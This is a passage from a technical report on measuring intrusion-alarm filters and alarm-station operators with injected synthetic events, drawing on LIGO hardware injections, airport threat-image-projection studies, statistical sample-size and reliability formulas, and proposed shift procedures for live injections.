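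Synthetic events injected before the filter measure both the filter's performance and the end-to-end detection rate. The mix of easy and subtle events should stay the same from month to month so that the results can be compared. The software records each event when it sends it, then adds the filter's score and decision, the time of any alarm on the console, and the operator's response. An event stays in the total even if the filter suppressed it, the operator never opened it, or the operator cleared it as an animal.

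The site may leave out of the count only events that never reached the filter because the injection software failed. It needs independent evidence of this, such as a copy of the signal recorded at the filter's input. If staff could drop an event just because nothing appeared on the console, they would soon dismiss real filter misses as technical faults.

The stream of synthetic events injected at the console keeps operators in practice and measures their judgement. These events bypass the filter, so adjusting the filter doesn't change how much practice operators get. The stream should include plenty of the subtle cases that the filter drops, which the designers can find by running the library through a copy of the filter on a separate computer. It also needs harmless events so that the site can measure false alarms.

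The console stream can also test the assumption behind the 84 percent. If operators recognise 70 percent of the subtle events that the filter passes but only 40 percent of those it would have dropped, the operators and the filter tend to miss the same events. Making the filter more lenient would then help less than the simple calculation suggests, and better cameras or lighting might help more.

The site must keep the two sets of results separate. Suppose it adds 100 console events, half easy and half subtle, to the 200 in the example. Operators detect about 84 of them, and the combined rate for all 300 events is 74 percent. The end-to-end rate is still 69 percent. The combined rate overstates it by five points because a third of the events bypassed the filter.

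A site could instead use one stream, record the filter's decision on each event, and still send the suppressed events to the console. This would need fewer events and is a reasonable choice for a small site. But the site would have to count each suppressed event as a filter miss even if the operator then found the intruder, and it would be easy to get that count wrong.

### Injection in gravitational-wave detectors

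Physicists have combined different injection points for about two decades at LIGO, a pair of American detectors that measure gravitational waves from events such as black hole collisions. A passing wave slightly changes the distance between mirrors, and software searches the data for the resulting pattern. As with intrusions, real signals are rare amid constant noise.

*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of test. In a hardware injection, a device moves a mirror as a gravitational wave would, so the signal passes through the whole instrument. This resembles a staged intrusion. In a software injection, a program adds the signal to the data, which resembles inserting a synthetic signal before the filter. Physicists get most of their statistics from software injections, because they can run many without disturbing the detector, and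 use hardware injections to check whether the software ones are realistic.

Biwer and colleagues compared the strength of 19 hardware injections with the average of 50 software versions of each. Most agreed well, but one came out much weaker than expected because a burst of noise followed it. An alarm station could similarly use a few staged walks to validate the synthetic events and many synthetic events to measure the filter.

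A result from Biwer and colleagues shows how a first stage can affect a later score. A fast search program found 28 of 34 hardware injections. A second program then reconstructed the shape of those 28 signals, and its reconstructions matched the originals by 94 percent on average. Biwer and colleagues report both numbers. Quoting only the 94 percent would leave out the six signals that the first program missed, just as a score based only on displayed intrusions leaves out the suppressed ones.

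LIGO also uses a light sensor to record the laser beam that pushes the mirror, so physicists can compare the intended signal with the delivered one. This matters because the equipment sometimes fails. During the first observing run of the upgraded detectors, some long-running injections at one site stopped at random moments.

An incomplete log can cause a synthetic event to be mistaken for a real one. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, re-examined LIGO data from 2005 to 2010 with a modern search program and found a signal that turned out to be an old hardware injection missing from the records. It looked like an unreported collision of two neutron stars on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise alone would produce so strong a candidate less than once in a billion years.

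The earlier search program could not have found the injection, because it considered only signals that appeared while at least two detectors were running, and on that day only the one in Louisiana was. Fong and colleagues suggest that this may be why nobody listed the injection. Eighteen years later, it was briefly mistaken for a discovery. The public list, GWOSC's *S5 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, now includes it.

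The old program analysed 487 days of data from the two observing runs, while the modern one analysed 914, mostly because it could use periods with a single detector. Injections timed only for the 487 days would not have shown that the old program was missing the rest. Similarly, an alarm station that injects only when every camera and radar is working can't measure what it misses when one is down.

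LIGO has also tested its people with blind injections, in which only a small team knows that a signal is false. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a challenge in which the number of blind injections was "possibly zero", so analysts could not assume that a candidate was a test. In September 2010, an injected signal set off a full investigation. Partner telescopes searched the sky for an afterglow, as Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report* describes, and the scientists spent nearly six months on the analysis. Managers revealed that the signal was injected only after the collaboration had approved a paper announcing the discovery, according to Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!* (2012).

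That test covered the whole organisation, from the mirror to the final decision, and it succeeded. It also took a lot of resources. By 2016 LIGO had no plans for more blind injections, but openly labelled ones continue. *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers* (2026) describes signals from 18 simulated neutron stars that are injected throughout the current observations. Daily and weekly checks on these signals should reveal any sudden change in the instrument. Sending a few standard events to an alarm filter every day could likewise reveal changes caused by a software update or a camera fault.

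The comparison is limited because physicists can calculate what a collision of black holes should look like, but nobody can calculate the range of real intrusions in the same way. Intruders, unlike black holes, also try to avoid detection. Even a large set of well-made synthetic events may therefore leave out the kind of intrusion that matters.

### Reviewing what the filter suppressed

Injection tests the filter only on intrusions that somebody thought of. To find other mistakes, a site can have a person review a random sample of the real alarms that the filter suppressed. Most will show rain, foliage or animals, but some may show people the filter missed, such as a contractor taking a forbidden short cut or a trespasser who turned back. Because this video is unedited, nobody has to judge whether a synthetic event was a fair test of the filter.

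Reviewers may notice faults that no injected event would reveal, such as a camera that has slipped out of position or a zone where the filter suppresses far more than elsewhere. They are also well placed to catch the problem CPNI describes, in which the software gradually learns to ignore something people do regularly.

Suppose the filter suppresses 5,000 alarms a day and someone reviews 100 of them at random, which takes 25 minutes at 15 seconds a clip. A mistake that happens once has a 2 percent chance of being in the sample, while one that happens every day has an 87 percent chance of turning up at least once in 100 days. Random review can therefore find mistakes the filter makes repeatedly, but it will probably miss a single intruder, and it happens hours or days too late to stop one.

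If a reviewer checks a sample of 300 suppressed alarms and finds no people, the site can be 95 percent confident that people appear in fewer than 1 percent of all suppressed alarms. On a day with 5,000 suppressed alarms, that still allows almost 50 with people in them. The sample also doesn't give the filter's miss rate for intruders, because the total number of intruders is unknown. Injection supplies that total, so a site needs both sampling and injection.

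Alarms from the same rainstorm can be nearly identical, so the software should first group alarms that come from the same place at the same time and then sample the groups. A site could also review extra alarms whose scores fell just short of the threshold. This would probably find more mistakes per hour of work, but these alarms are not a random sample, so the site should keep them out of any estimate.

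The reviewers have the same difficulty as the operators, since they search hundreds of harmless clips for something that is rarely there. If synthetic intrusions are injected before the filter, the site can check the reviewers by adding the ones the filter suppressed to the review pile along with the real alarms. If reviewers find 16 out of 20, they probably miss some real people too, and the site should be more cautious about trusting a sample in which they find no one.

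### How many events a filter test needs

If a filter passes a proportion p of intrusions, the probability that it passes n independent ones in a row is pⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least p, the site needs enough successes in a row that a worse filter would manage them less than 5 percent of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For a pass rate of 95 percent this is 58.4, so the site needs 59 events with no misses. For 90 percent it needs 29. The last column of the table below gives the number for a test that allows one miss.

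| Pass rate to demonstrate | Events needed with no misses | Events needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

American guidance on perimeter sensors follows the same logic. Horowitz explains that the NRC recommends a 90 percent probability of detection with 95 percent confidence, which can be shown by detecting 30 intrusions in 30 tests. Sandia's 35 detections in 35 tests demonstrate 92 percent for each type of intruder. The guidance also allows one test a week for a year, with at least 50 detections in 52 tests. By the same kind of calculation, exactly 50 detections demonstrate only about 88 percent.

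These rules predate filters like DMA. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) was still the current version in April 2026, although the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* had called it technically out of date and noted that new technologies need different tests. The NRC's draft revision, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), would require both the plant and a qualified independent body to test a novel system before the regulator considers it.

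Even a good filter can easily fail a test that allows no misses. A filter that really passes 99 percent of intrusions has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 events without a miss. If the site allows one miss in 93 events, the chance rises to 76 percent. The site must choose the rule before the test starts, because the 95 percent confidence no longer applies if staff respond to a miss by running more events until they get 59 successes in a row.

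The site also needs this number of events for each kind of intrusion it wants to draw a conclusion about. If it tested only easy events, the filter in the worked example would have about a 30 percent chance of passing 59 in a row, and the site would not learn that the filter drops 40 percent of subtle events. Demonstrating 95 percent for easy and subtle events, by day and by night, takes four sets of 59, or 236 events.

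That would be too many events to inject during shifts over a short period, but most of them need not involve an operator. Staff can run recorded events through a copy of the filter on a separate computer, then use a smaller number of live ones to confirm that the installed filter produces the same results. The count starts again each time the filter is retrained.

These numbers hold only if the events are independent and represent real intrusions. Fifty-nine copies of one walk that differ slightly in brightness are closer to one test than to 59. Even staged tests use substitutes. The NRC's guidance covers intruders who weigh as little as 35 kilograms, but Russell notes that such people are hard to find, so the testers are larger. Russell's plan also replaces crawling, jumping and rolling people with a metal sphere that someone drags over the ground. The sphere is harder for radar to detect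 than a crawling person, which makes it a demanding test of the radar, but it doesn't show how a thermal camera would respond to a human body.

Real intruders are not a random sample either, because they may study a site and choose the time and place that suit them. If a filter passes 59 out of 59 representative events, it probably recognises at least 95 percent of intrusions like those. Someone who looks for the other 5 percent may find them, so a site also needs tests by people trying to beat the system. The NRC asked Sandia to arrange such tests for DMA.

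## Deciding how many events to inject and how far to trust the scores

A site can run hundreds of events through a copy of its filter in an afternoon, but each operator has to judge events one at a time, on real shifts. Operators' scores also have to be more precise, because managers use them to compare people, and people who do the same job often differ by only a few percentage points. A test of a filter only has to show that it exceeds a set pass rate, which 59 events without a miss can demonstrate.

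Psychologists judge such scores by their reliability and validity. A score is reliable if the operator would get about the same result on an equivalent test. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case the ability to find real threats. In Donald's surveillance experiment, the scores on inserted objects were not valid in this sense, because they hardly correlated with the number of real targets people found.

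### How reliability grows with the number of events

Classical test theory treats a measured score as a true score plus random error. The true score is what a person would average over an endless series of equivalent events. With TIP, much of the error comes from the luck of the draw, because each screener gets different images. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from true differences between them:

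reliability = σ<sub>T</sub>² / (σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²)

Here σ<sub>T</sub>² is the variance of the true scores and σ<sub>e</sub>² is the variance of the errors. At 0 the scores are pure luck, and at 1 they contain no error. Buser and colleagues cite the usual standards for psychological tests, which require at least 0.7 for a first impression or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect individuals, such as sending someone for retraining.

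Luck evens out over more events. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability r₂ of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

Each improvement in reliability takes more additional events than the one before. If 50 events give a reliability of 0.5, for example, 100 give 0.67, 200 give 0.8 and 450 give 0.9.

The standard error converts reliability into percentage points:

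SE = σ<sub>X</sub> √(1 − r)

σ<sub>X</sub> is the standard deviation of the measured scores. If screeners' hit rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error is 3.3 points. A screener who scores 85 percent then probably has a true hit rate between 79 and 91 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

### Four years of scores at one airport

These formulas might not work for TIP, because every image is a new combination of bag and threat, the library changes, and screeners may improve during the six months over which airports often collect scores. Buser and colleagues therefore tested the Spearman–Brown formula on the four years of data from their European airport, which included 1,199,838 TIP events.

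Buser and colleagues paired each screener's consecutive events and randomly split each pair between two halves of the data, so that both halves covered the same period. Then they correlated the screeners' hit rates in the two halves and averaged the result over 10,000 random splits. The formula accurately predicted the reliability of halves with 5 to 50 events from the reliability of halves with 25, so they could use it to calculate how many events each screener needed.

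| Half-year | Events for 0.7 | Events for 0.8 | Events for 0.9 | Screeners with too few events for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 | – |

On average, a screener saw 345 events in a half-year. The 410 a year mentioned earlier is a lower rate because it averages over all 728 people, many of whom worked there for only part of the four years. In the last half-year, no screener saw enough events for a reliability of 0.9.

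The required number doubled because the screeners' hit rates rose. The average was below 90 percent in the first five half-years, and as it climbed, the scores bunched together near the top. Random error shrank, but the true differences between screeners shrank faster, so each person's score became more precise in percentage points but less useful for ranking people. With 90 events, for instance, the margin of error is about 7 points either way for someone who finds 85 percent of threats and 4.5 points for someone who finds 95 percent.

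Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had merely got used to the images. The airport said it replaced at least 10 percent of its TIP images every year, so some could have stayed in use for the whole study. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easiest items when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent. That should make the ranking more reliable, but it will lower everyone's score, and a manager who overlooks the change may think the staff have got worse.

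Hofer and Schwaninger had found much lower reliability in cabin screening. They correlated screeners' hit rates on odd and even days and got only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. For hold baggage, the same method gave 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. They did not adjust for each half containing only half the events. The Spearman–Brown correction raises the seven-month cabin result from 0.33 to 0.50, which is still too low for judging individuals, and the one-month hold-baggage result from 0.70 to 0.82.

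The cabin screeners' hit rates were very high from the start, so their scores had the same ceiling problem. The hold-baggage library was harder, and its combined images removed some of the luck from the scores. Alarm stations could reduce luck in the same way by injecting complete prerecorded alarms. They could also give every operator the same set of events over several months, in a different order, so that nobody's score depended on getting easier events.

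### TIP scores and covert tests

To check the validity of TIP scores, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests (the paper also gives the number as 1,194). Staff found the hidden item in 79 percent of the tests.

Screeners with higher TIP hit rates were more likely to pass covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by a factor of 1.46 for each standard deviation in hit rate. (The paper's text gives 1.48, but its model implies 1.46.) If an average screener passes 79 percent of tests, one who scores a standard deviation above average should pass about 85 percent, and one a standard deviation below about 72 percent. This difference is useful, but the difficulty of the test mattered more. The odds of passing the most complex tests were about an eighth of those for the simplest.

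TIP hit rates were higher than covert-test hit rates, so a screener who finds 90 percent of TIP images will probably find fewer than 90 percent of real threats. Buser and colleagues suggest that this is because some TIP images are unrealistic or too easy. Familiar images may also have raised the TIP scores. A covert test counted as a success only if staff found the item, so a poor hand search could cause a failure even when the screener had judged the X-ray correctly.

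The score is therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many bombs they would find. Buser and colleagues also consider it suitable for comparing performance over time, but this seems less certain because their data can't show how much of the four-year improvement came from familiarity with the images.

Earlier evidence on whether TIP results match covert-test results was mixed. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, tested a 72-image tablet exercise on American screeners and also had their TIP and covert-test results. According to Buser and colleagues, the TIP and covert-test results correlated at 0.31 in one set of data and not at all in another. Mitroff and colleagues disclosed that two of them co-owned a company that assesses security staff. That is reason for some caution about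 the tablet exercise, but it hardly explains why TIP and covert-test results were uncorrelated in one set of data.

A more likely explanation is that covert tests are too rare to give individuals a reliable score. Even if two measures reflect exactly the same skill, error limits the correlation between them to about

maximum correlation = √(r<sub>1</sub> r<sub>2</sub>)

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are their reliabilities. If TIP scores have a reliability of 0.7 and covert-test scores only 0.2, the correlation can't be expected to exceed 0.37. A result of 0.31 would then be impressive, and a result near zero could easily be bad luck. Buser and colleagues had only about 2.5 covert tests per screener, but they predicted the outcome of each test instead of calculating a covert-test score for each person. They also had an average of 1,072 TIP events for each screener, so those scores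 contained little random error.

An alarm station should check in the same way whether operators who do well on synthetic events also do well on staged intrusions. If the relationship were as strong as at the airport, the station would need about 330 staged tests for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. At two tests a month, that would take nearly 14 years. Ten sites working together could finish in about 16 months if they used similar events and tests. They would probably need somewhat longer, because scores from fewer events contain more error and so predict less well.

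Staged tests would still be necessary even if the correlation were good. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no TIP image. Covert tests remind them that a threat can be real.

### One event per shift

Suppose an alarm operator works 90 shifts in half a year and judges an average of one synthetic intrusion per shift. If operators differ from one another as much as those screeners did, the average results of Buser and colleagues give a rough idea of the reliability. They needed 125 events for 0.7, so 90 events are 0.72 times as many:

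r = (0.72 × 0.7) / [1 + (0.72 − 1) × 0.7] = 0.63

| Reliability | Events needed | Time at one event per shift | Operators placed in the wrong half of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 90 | 6 months | 21% |
| 0.7 | 125 | 8 months | 18% |
| 0.8 | 214 | 14 months | 15% |
| 0.9 | 481 | 32 months | 10% |

The last column assumes that true scores and errors both follow a normal curve. After six months, about one operator in five appears in the wrong half of the staff by score. A low score at that point is reason enough to talk to an operator, but not to take them off duty.

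Short reporting periods make the problem much worse. The US airport security agency, TSA, requires extra training for any screener who detects less than a target percentage of TIP images in a single month (Grover, 2016, *Aviation Security*, Government Accountability Office testimony to the US Senate). The target is secret. An alarm operator in the example would judge only 15 events a month. With a target of 80 percent, an operator whose true hit rate is 85 percent would miss the target in about 18 percent of months and have a 90 percent chance of missing it at least once a year. An operator whose true hit rate is 75 percent would meet the target in 46 percent of months.

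Busy airports have more data, but perhaps not enough for monthly decisions. At 345 events per half-year, the screeners in Europe saw about 57 a month, which would give a reliability of only about 0.5. Errors in the scores matter a great deal if a low monthly score affects pay, but they do little harm if the scores are used only to offer extra practice, since practice won't hurt a good screener.

The result for 90 events also depends on how similar a station's operators are. If their true hit rates averaged 75 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 90 events would give a reliability of 0.84. If every operator had a true hit rate of 95 percent or more, the scores might hardly distinguish them.

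A single station can't easily find out which case applies to it. Suppose it has 20 operators, splits their 90 events into halves and estimates a reliability of 0.63. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.86. Repeating the split 10,000 times would not help much, because the shortage is of operators. The station can, however, still calculate a margin of error for each person from the hit rate H and the number of events n:

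margin of error ≈ 1.96 √[H(1 − H) / n]

A hit rate of 85 percent over 90 events has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Managers should see that margin next to the score and should not treat scores of 83 and 87 percent as different.

### Getting more out of the events

A station could wait longer, inject more often or combine the scores of several operators.

Waiting takes little effort, but the score may be out of date by the time it is reliable. In the 14 months it takes to reach a reliability of 0.8, the operator may have improved, and the station may have replaced cameras or retrained the filter. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes a stable true score, which becomes less plausible as the period gets longer. A struggling operator could also go more than a year without help.

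The station would have to inject about 2.4 events per shift to reach 214 in half a year instead. For a reliability of 0.9, it would need more than five per shift. Operators would spend more of their time on artificial alarms, and the events would become familiar sooner. The scores would also be a poorer measure of how operators perform when intruders are rare.

Combining the scores of a five-person team gives 450 events in half a year, which shrinks the margin of error on the team's hit rate to about 3 points. Managers can use the combined hit rate to see whether the team has improved since last year. But a weak operator can go unnoticed in the team's average. If four operators find 90 percent of intrusions and the fifth finds 60 percent, the team scores 84 percent, which may not worry its managers.

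If operators join teams at random, averaging scores over five people does not make it easier to rank teams. Averaging reduces the luck in the scores, but it reduces the true differences between teams in the same proportion, so the reliability stays at 0.63. Team scores are more reliable only if the teams differ by more than random assignment would produce, for instance because one has a better supervisor or calmer shifts.

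Harder events can help distinguish between operators without taking up more time. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that a library used to assess individuals could leave out the very easiest and very hardest items, because nearly everyone gets the same result on them. But a library that separates operators well no longer represents the intrusions a site expects, so a hit rate of 70 percent on difficult events does not mean that operators would miss three real intruders in ten. A station could keep a fixed representative set to estimate its detection rate and add difficult events to compare operators.

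The station could also measure individual skill away from the live console. In *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, Hofer and Schwaninger gave 62 people computer tests of 128 X-ray images, half of them with a bomb. The test's reliability was between 0.82 and 0.93, depending on the group and on whether people had trained beforehand. The test scores counted correct judgements of harmless bags as well as hits, so they aren't directly comparable with TIP hit rates. Still, one sitting of such a test collects as many judgements as an alarm operator would make on synthetic events in more than eight months.

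A computer test can't measure how alert operators are at four in the morning, though. A small station would probably do best to use the test to decide who needs training, and the combined results from live shifts to monitor how alert its staff are.

### Choosing the injection rate

Airports usually insert threats into 1 to 4 percent of bags. Hofer and Schwaninger used rates of 2 percent for cabin baggage (one event per 50 bags) and 3.3 percent for hold baggage (one per 30). These rates produce plenty of data because screeners inspect so many bags. The 345 events per half-year in the European study correspond to nearly 12,000 bags per screener.

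An alarm station that copied the European airport's 2.9 percent could end up with almost no data. The next table applies that percentage to stations with different numbers of nuisance alarms, again for an operator who works 90 shifts in half a year. The last column assumes that operators differ as much as the screeners did.

| Nuisance alarms per shift | Synthetic intrusions in half a year | Reliability |
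|---|---|---|
| 200 | 538 | 0.91 |
| 34 | 91 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 |

The airport's percentage would suit a station with 34 nuisance alarms per shift, if one event per shift is enough. At 200 alarms, the same percentage would mean six synthetic intrusions per shift, which may be more than operators can handle. A station with a good filter would learn almost nothing from 13 or three events.

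That station therefore has to choose the number of events first and accept the resulting percentage. With one synthetic intrusion and one nuisance alarm per shift, half of all alarms would contain an apparent intruder. If the filter were as effective as Sandia's ReKon system, which let through one nuisance alarm every 50 days, nearly every alarm would be synthetic. Operators would soon learn that an alarm almost certainly means a test, and they may then hesitate when a real intruder appears.

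Injecting harmless events as well would make operators look carefully before declaring an intrusion, because many alarms would again have innocent causes. However, operators would be no less likely to assume that an alarm was artificial. A station with very few real alarms may be better off injecting events less than once per shift and measuring its operators in a simulator, giving up individual scores from live work.

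The number of events per shift should vary, whatever the average. Operators who always get exactly one event can relax as soon as it is over. The software can instead give each minute of the shift the same small chance of an event, set to average one event per shift. About 37 percent of shifts will then have no event, another 37 percent will have one, and 26 percent will have two or more. Operators can't tell from an early event whether another will follow. But some operators will get more events than others, typically between 71 and 109 in half a year, so the software should report the number of events behind each score.

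These calculations concern measurement. The best rate for keeping operators alert could be quite different, and laboratory researchers are still studying it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests whether injected targets help people find other rare targets, including ones that look different from the injected ones, and whether the benefit depends on feedback. A station that can't inject enough events to rank its operators might still inject a few to keep them alert.

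### Counting false alarms

More events make a hit rate more reliable, but the rate still depends on how readily a screener raises the alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger note that regulators nevertheless sometimes prefer the hit rate when judging screeners by TIP. They suggest that on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many screeners became more willing to reject bags, which would have raised their hit rates without making them better at recognising threats.

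One remedy is to calculate sensitivity from hits and false alarms together, but the common measures can disagree. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using A′ alongside d′. It estimates how well someone separates threats from harmless items, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The formula applies when H is at least as high as F.

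Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found a problem with both d′ and A′. They asked 31 professional screeners to judge bags normally and then to be readier to report a threat. The instruction should have changed only the screeners' criterion, and eye-tracking suggested that they searched the images in much the same way. Yet d′ and A′ both fell, as if the screeners had become worse at the task. In contrast, d<sub>a</sub>, which corrects for unequal spreads, stayed constant when calculated with a spread ratio of 0.6. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, they estimated the ratio at 0.5, and they recommend always calculating d<sub>a</sub> with that value in addition to d′.

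The choice of measure can change who comes out ahead. Suppose a cautious operator and a suspicious one have the following results:

| | Cautious operator | Suspicious operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| A′ | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| d<sub>a</sub> with a ratio of 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| d<sub>a</sub> with a ratio of 0.65 | 2.27 | 2.17 |

The suspicious operator has the higher hit rate, but the cautious one has a clearly higher d′. Their d<sub>a</sub> scores are nearly equal, and which is higher depends on the assumed ratio. Nobody has measured that ratio for alarm video, so a station should not rank people by a small difference in any of these figures. It should report the hit rate and the false alarm rate side by side. In a shift with 200 nuisance alarms, the cautious operator would respond needlessly to about ten, compared with 40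 for the suspicious one. That difference may matter more to the site than which operator has the higher sensitivity.

Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate at their airport because the system stored only the total number of other bags that screeners had rejected. Many of those rejections were correct, since the bags contained electronics that the passenger should have taken out or too much liquid.

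Alarm stations have an advantage here because the system can log every alarm and whether the operator cleared it, and someone can record what the patrol found after each declared intrusion. Real intruders are so rare that the station can treat nearly all other alarms as harmless.

At 200 alarms per shift, an operator judges 18,000 in half a year. If those judgments were independent, the margin of error on a false alarm rate of 5 percent would be 0.3 percentage points. The real margin is wider, since one storm can cause hundreds of similar alarms. Comparisons can also be unfair if one operator works more windy nights than another, so the station should compare operators on similar kinds of alarm.

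If a filter removes most nuisance alarms, the station will have to inject harmless ones, as the hold-baggage system did. Measuring the false alarm rate takes many of them. With 90 harmless events, a false alarm rate of 5 percent has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is barely enough to distinguish a careful operator from one who raises twice as many false alarms. If the station turned half of its 90 synthetic events into harmless ones, each operator would judge only 45 intrusions, and the reliability of the hit rate would fall from 0.63 to 0.46. It would be better to add harmless events than to replace intrusions with them.

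### Missing records and leaked tests

All of this assumes complete records, which the United States did not have. TSA policy required airport staff to download TIP results from each X-ray machine and upload them to a national database every month. Grover reported that nearly 14 percent of airports submitted no TIP results in the 2013 financial year, and others may have submitted only part of theirs.

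The share of the largest airports reporting no results fell from 18 percent in 2012 to zero in 2014, while the share among the smallest rose from 6 to 19 percent. TSA officials explained that new X-ray machines had been incompatible with the TIP software, so staff had switched TIP off for long periods. Many older machines could not upload results automatically, and some airports did not upload them by hand. TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. It had also paused automatic uploading while it reviewed its cybersecurity, after hackers broke into another federal agency.

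Where TIP was off, screeners got neither the practice nor the extra training that a low score would have triggered. GAO's full report, *Aviation Security*, followed in September 2016 and left out TIP scores because the data were too incomplete to describe national trends.

The pass rates from TSA's local covert tests were probably too high. In the 2015 financial year, TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. The contractor's results differed from the local ones at most of these airports, and screeners generally did worse in the contractor's tests. Officials already suspected that some local tests had not stayed secret, and the contractor's first results seemed to confirm this. Later results showed a smaller gap.

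GAO made three recommendations and has since closed all of them as implemented. TSA issued new rules for collecting TIP data in October 2016 and began sending its regions monthly lists of airports with missing results. In one region, four airports were on the October list. Three later supplied their data, and the fourth had too few passengers to produce any. TSA also began tracking whether airports acted on the weaknesses that covert tests revealed.

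The remaining recommendation was to analyse TIP results nationally and use them to improve training. TSA looked at several months of data and concluded in 2017 that TIP was effective for vigilance but not much help in designing training, because the software inserts threats into bags at random. GAO accepted that the analysis met the recommendation. TSA's conclusion about training seems too pessimistic. Random insertion makes one screener's score noisy, but a large agency collects enough events that it should be able to see which kinds of threat its staff miss most often. TSA had been planning such a comparison in 2016.

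An alarm station can avoid some of these problems by setting up its software to compare the number of events it was supposed to inject with the number it recorded, and to alert a manager when they differ. The software should also record each event's zone, weather and difficulty, so that the station can learn from all its operators' misses combined, even when it has too few events to judge any one operator. For staged intrusions, secrecy will be harder to keep than at an airport, because the guards are a small group who know one another. A site should occasionally bring in outside testers and check whether its operators do as well against them as in its usual tests.

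## Running injections on shift without delaying a real response

A synthetic intrusion on a live shift takes up an operator's attention while a real intruder could be at the fence. The procedure must therefore ensure that a test never hides a real alarm or delays the guards. No nuclear site seems to have published such a procedure. The one below is a design based on airport practice and American rules for alarm stations.

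### Authorising an event

Someone has to approve each event in advance, but an event works better as a test if few people know when it will happen. Covert tests at American airports had the same problem. For safety, TSA inspectors told the local police on the morning of a test, but they told local managers only after testing had started.

A security manager could authorise events for a set period, such as an average of one per shift for the next month, and let the software choose when each one runs. A test controller, on duty outside the alarm station, would see when an event was running and could stop it at any time. This takes up someone's time on every shift, so a site that can't spare anyone should inject events only when a supervisor is free to do the job.

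The authorisation should also list when the software must not inject, such as during an unresolved real alarm, a camera failure, a shortage of guards or a raised threat level. Operators then get no practice on their most difficult shifts, so the site has to train them for those shifts in a simulator.

U.S. federal regulations (eCFR) require a reactor's intrusion alarms and video to appear at the same time in two staffed alarm stations, which complicates the choice of who should see a synthetic event. A call between the two operators will reveal a synthetic alarm that appears in only one station, but showing it in both distracts both operators at once.

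It is safer to show the event in only one station and tell the operator in the other beforehand. That operator keeps watching the real site and treats the event as real if the colleague calls. The site can then test only one operator at a time, and the other has to keep the test secret. The same rules forbid any activity in either station that interferes with the operators' duties, so a plant would have to agree with the NRC beforehand that its injections don't interfere.

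### From the alarm to the operator's decision

Suppose an alarm sounds for a zone on the north fence, and the console plays a 15-second recorded clip of a synthetic figure climbing over. The system's designers must choose whether to insert the figure only into the clip or into the live picture as well. Altering the live picture is more convincing because the intruder doesn't vanish when the clip ends, but then the operator can't see what is really happening in the zone.

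The live picture should therefore stay real, even though some operators will notice that the intruder is missing from it. A rule that the NRC (2026) proposed in June would require reactors to provide both real-time and recorded video of perimeter activity around each alarm. A plant that replaced the real-time video with a synthetic scene would have trouble complying. If a site alters live video, for instance to test open surveillance, someone else must watch the unaltered picture on another screen throughout.

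Operators should treat every apparent intruder as real until the software discloses the test, so the console should have no button for reporting a suspected test. They also need a button that removes all synthetic events in an emergency. Pressing it reveals whether an intruder is real, so operators may be tempted to use it to check. The site can log each use, leave any event it removes out of the operator's score, and talk to anyone who presses the button often.

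### Disclosing the test before or after the call to the guards

The timing of the disclosure determines how much of the response the event tests, and how much disruption it causes.

| When the message appears | What the event tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the operator declares an intrusion | Recognition of the intruder | The call and the response remain untested |
| After the call, before the guards move | Recognition and the call | A late message sends armed guards out for nothing |
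| After the guards reach the fence | The whole response | Guards leave their posts, and repeated trips may make them slower |

A station with three shifts a day and one injected event per shift runs 1,095 events a year. If operators recognise 85 percent of the intruders and the system discloses each injection only after the call, they would make about 930 calls a year about synthetic intruders. On ordinary shifts, the disclosure message should therefore appear before the operator calls. The site can test the call and the response in a few exercises a year, with a controller beside the guards.

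For early disclosure to work, the message has to appear before the operator reaches for the radio. If a designer makes time for this by holding every call for three seconds while the software checks whether the event is synthetic, the response to every real intruder will also be delayed by three seconds, and a fault in the check could block the call entirely.

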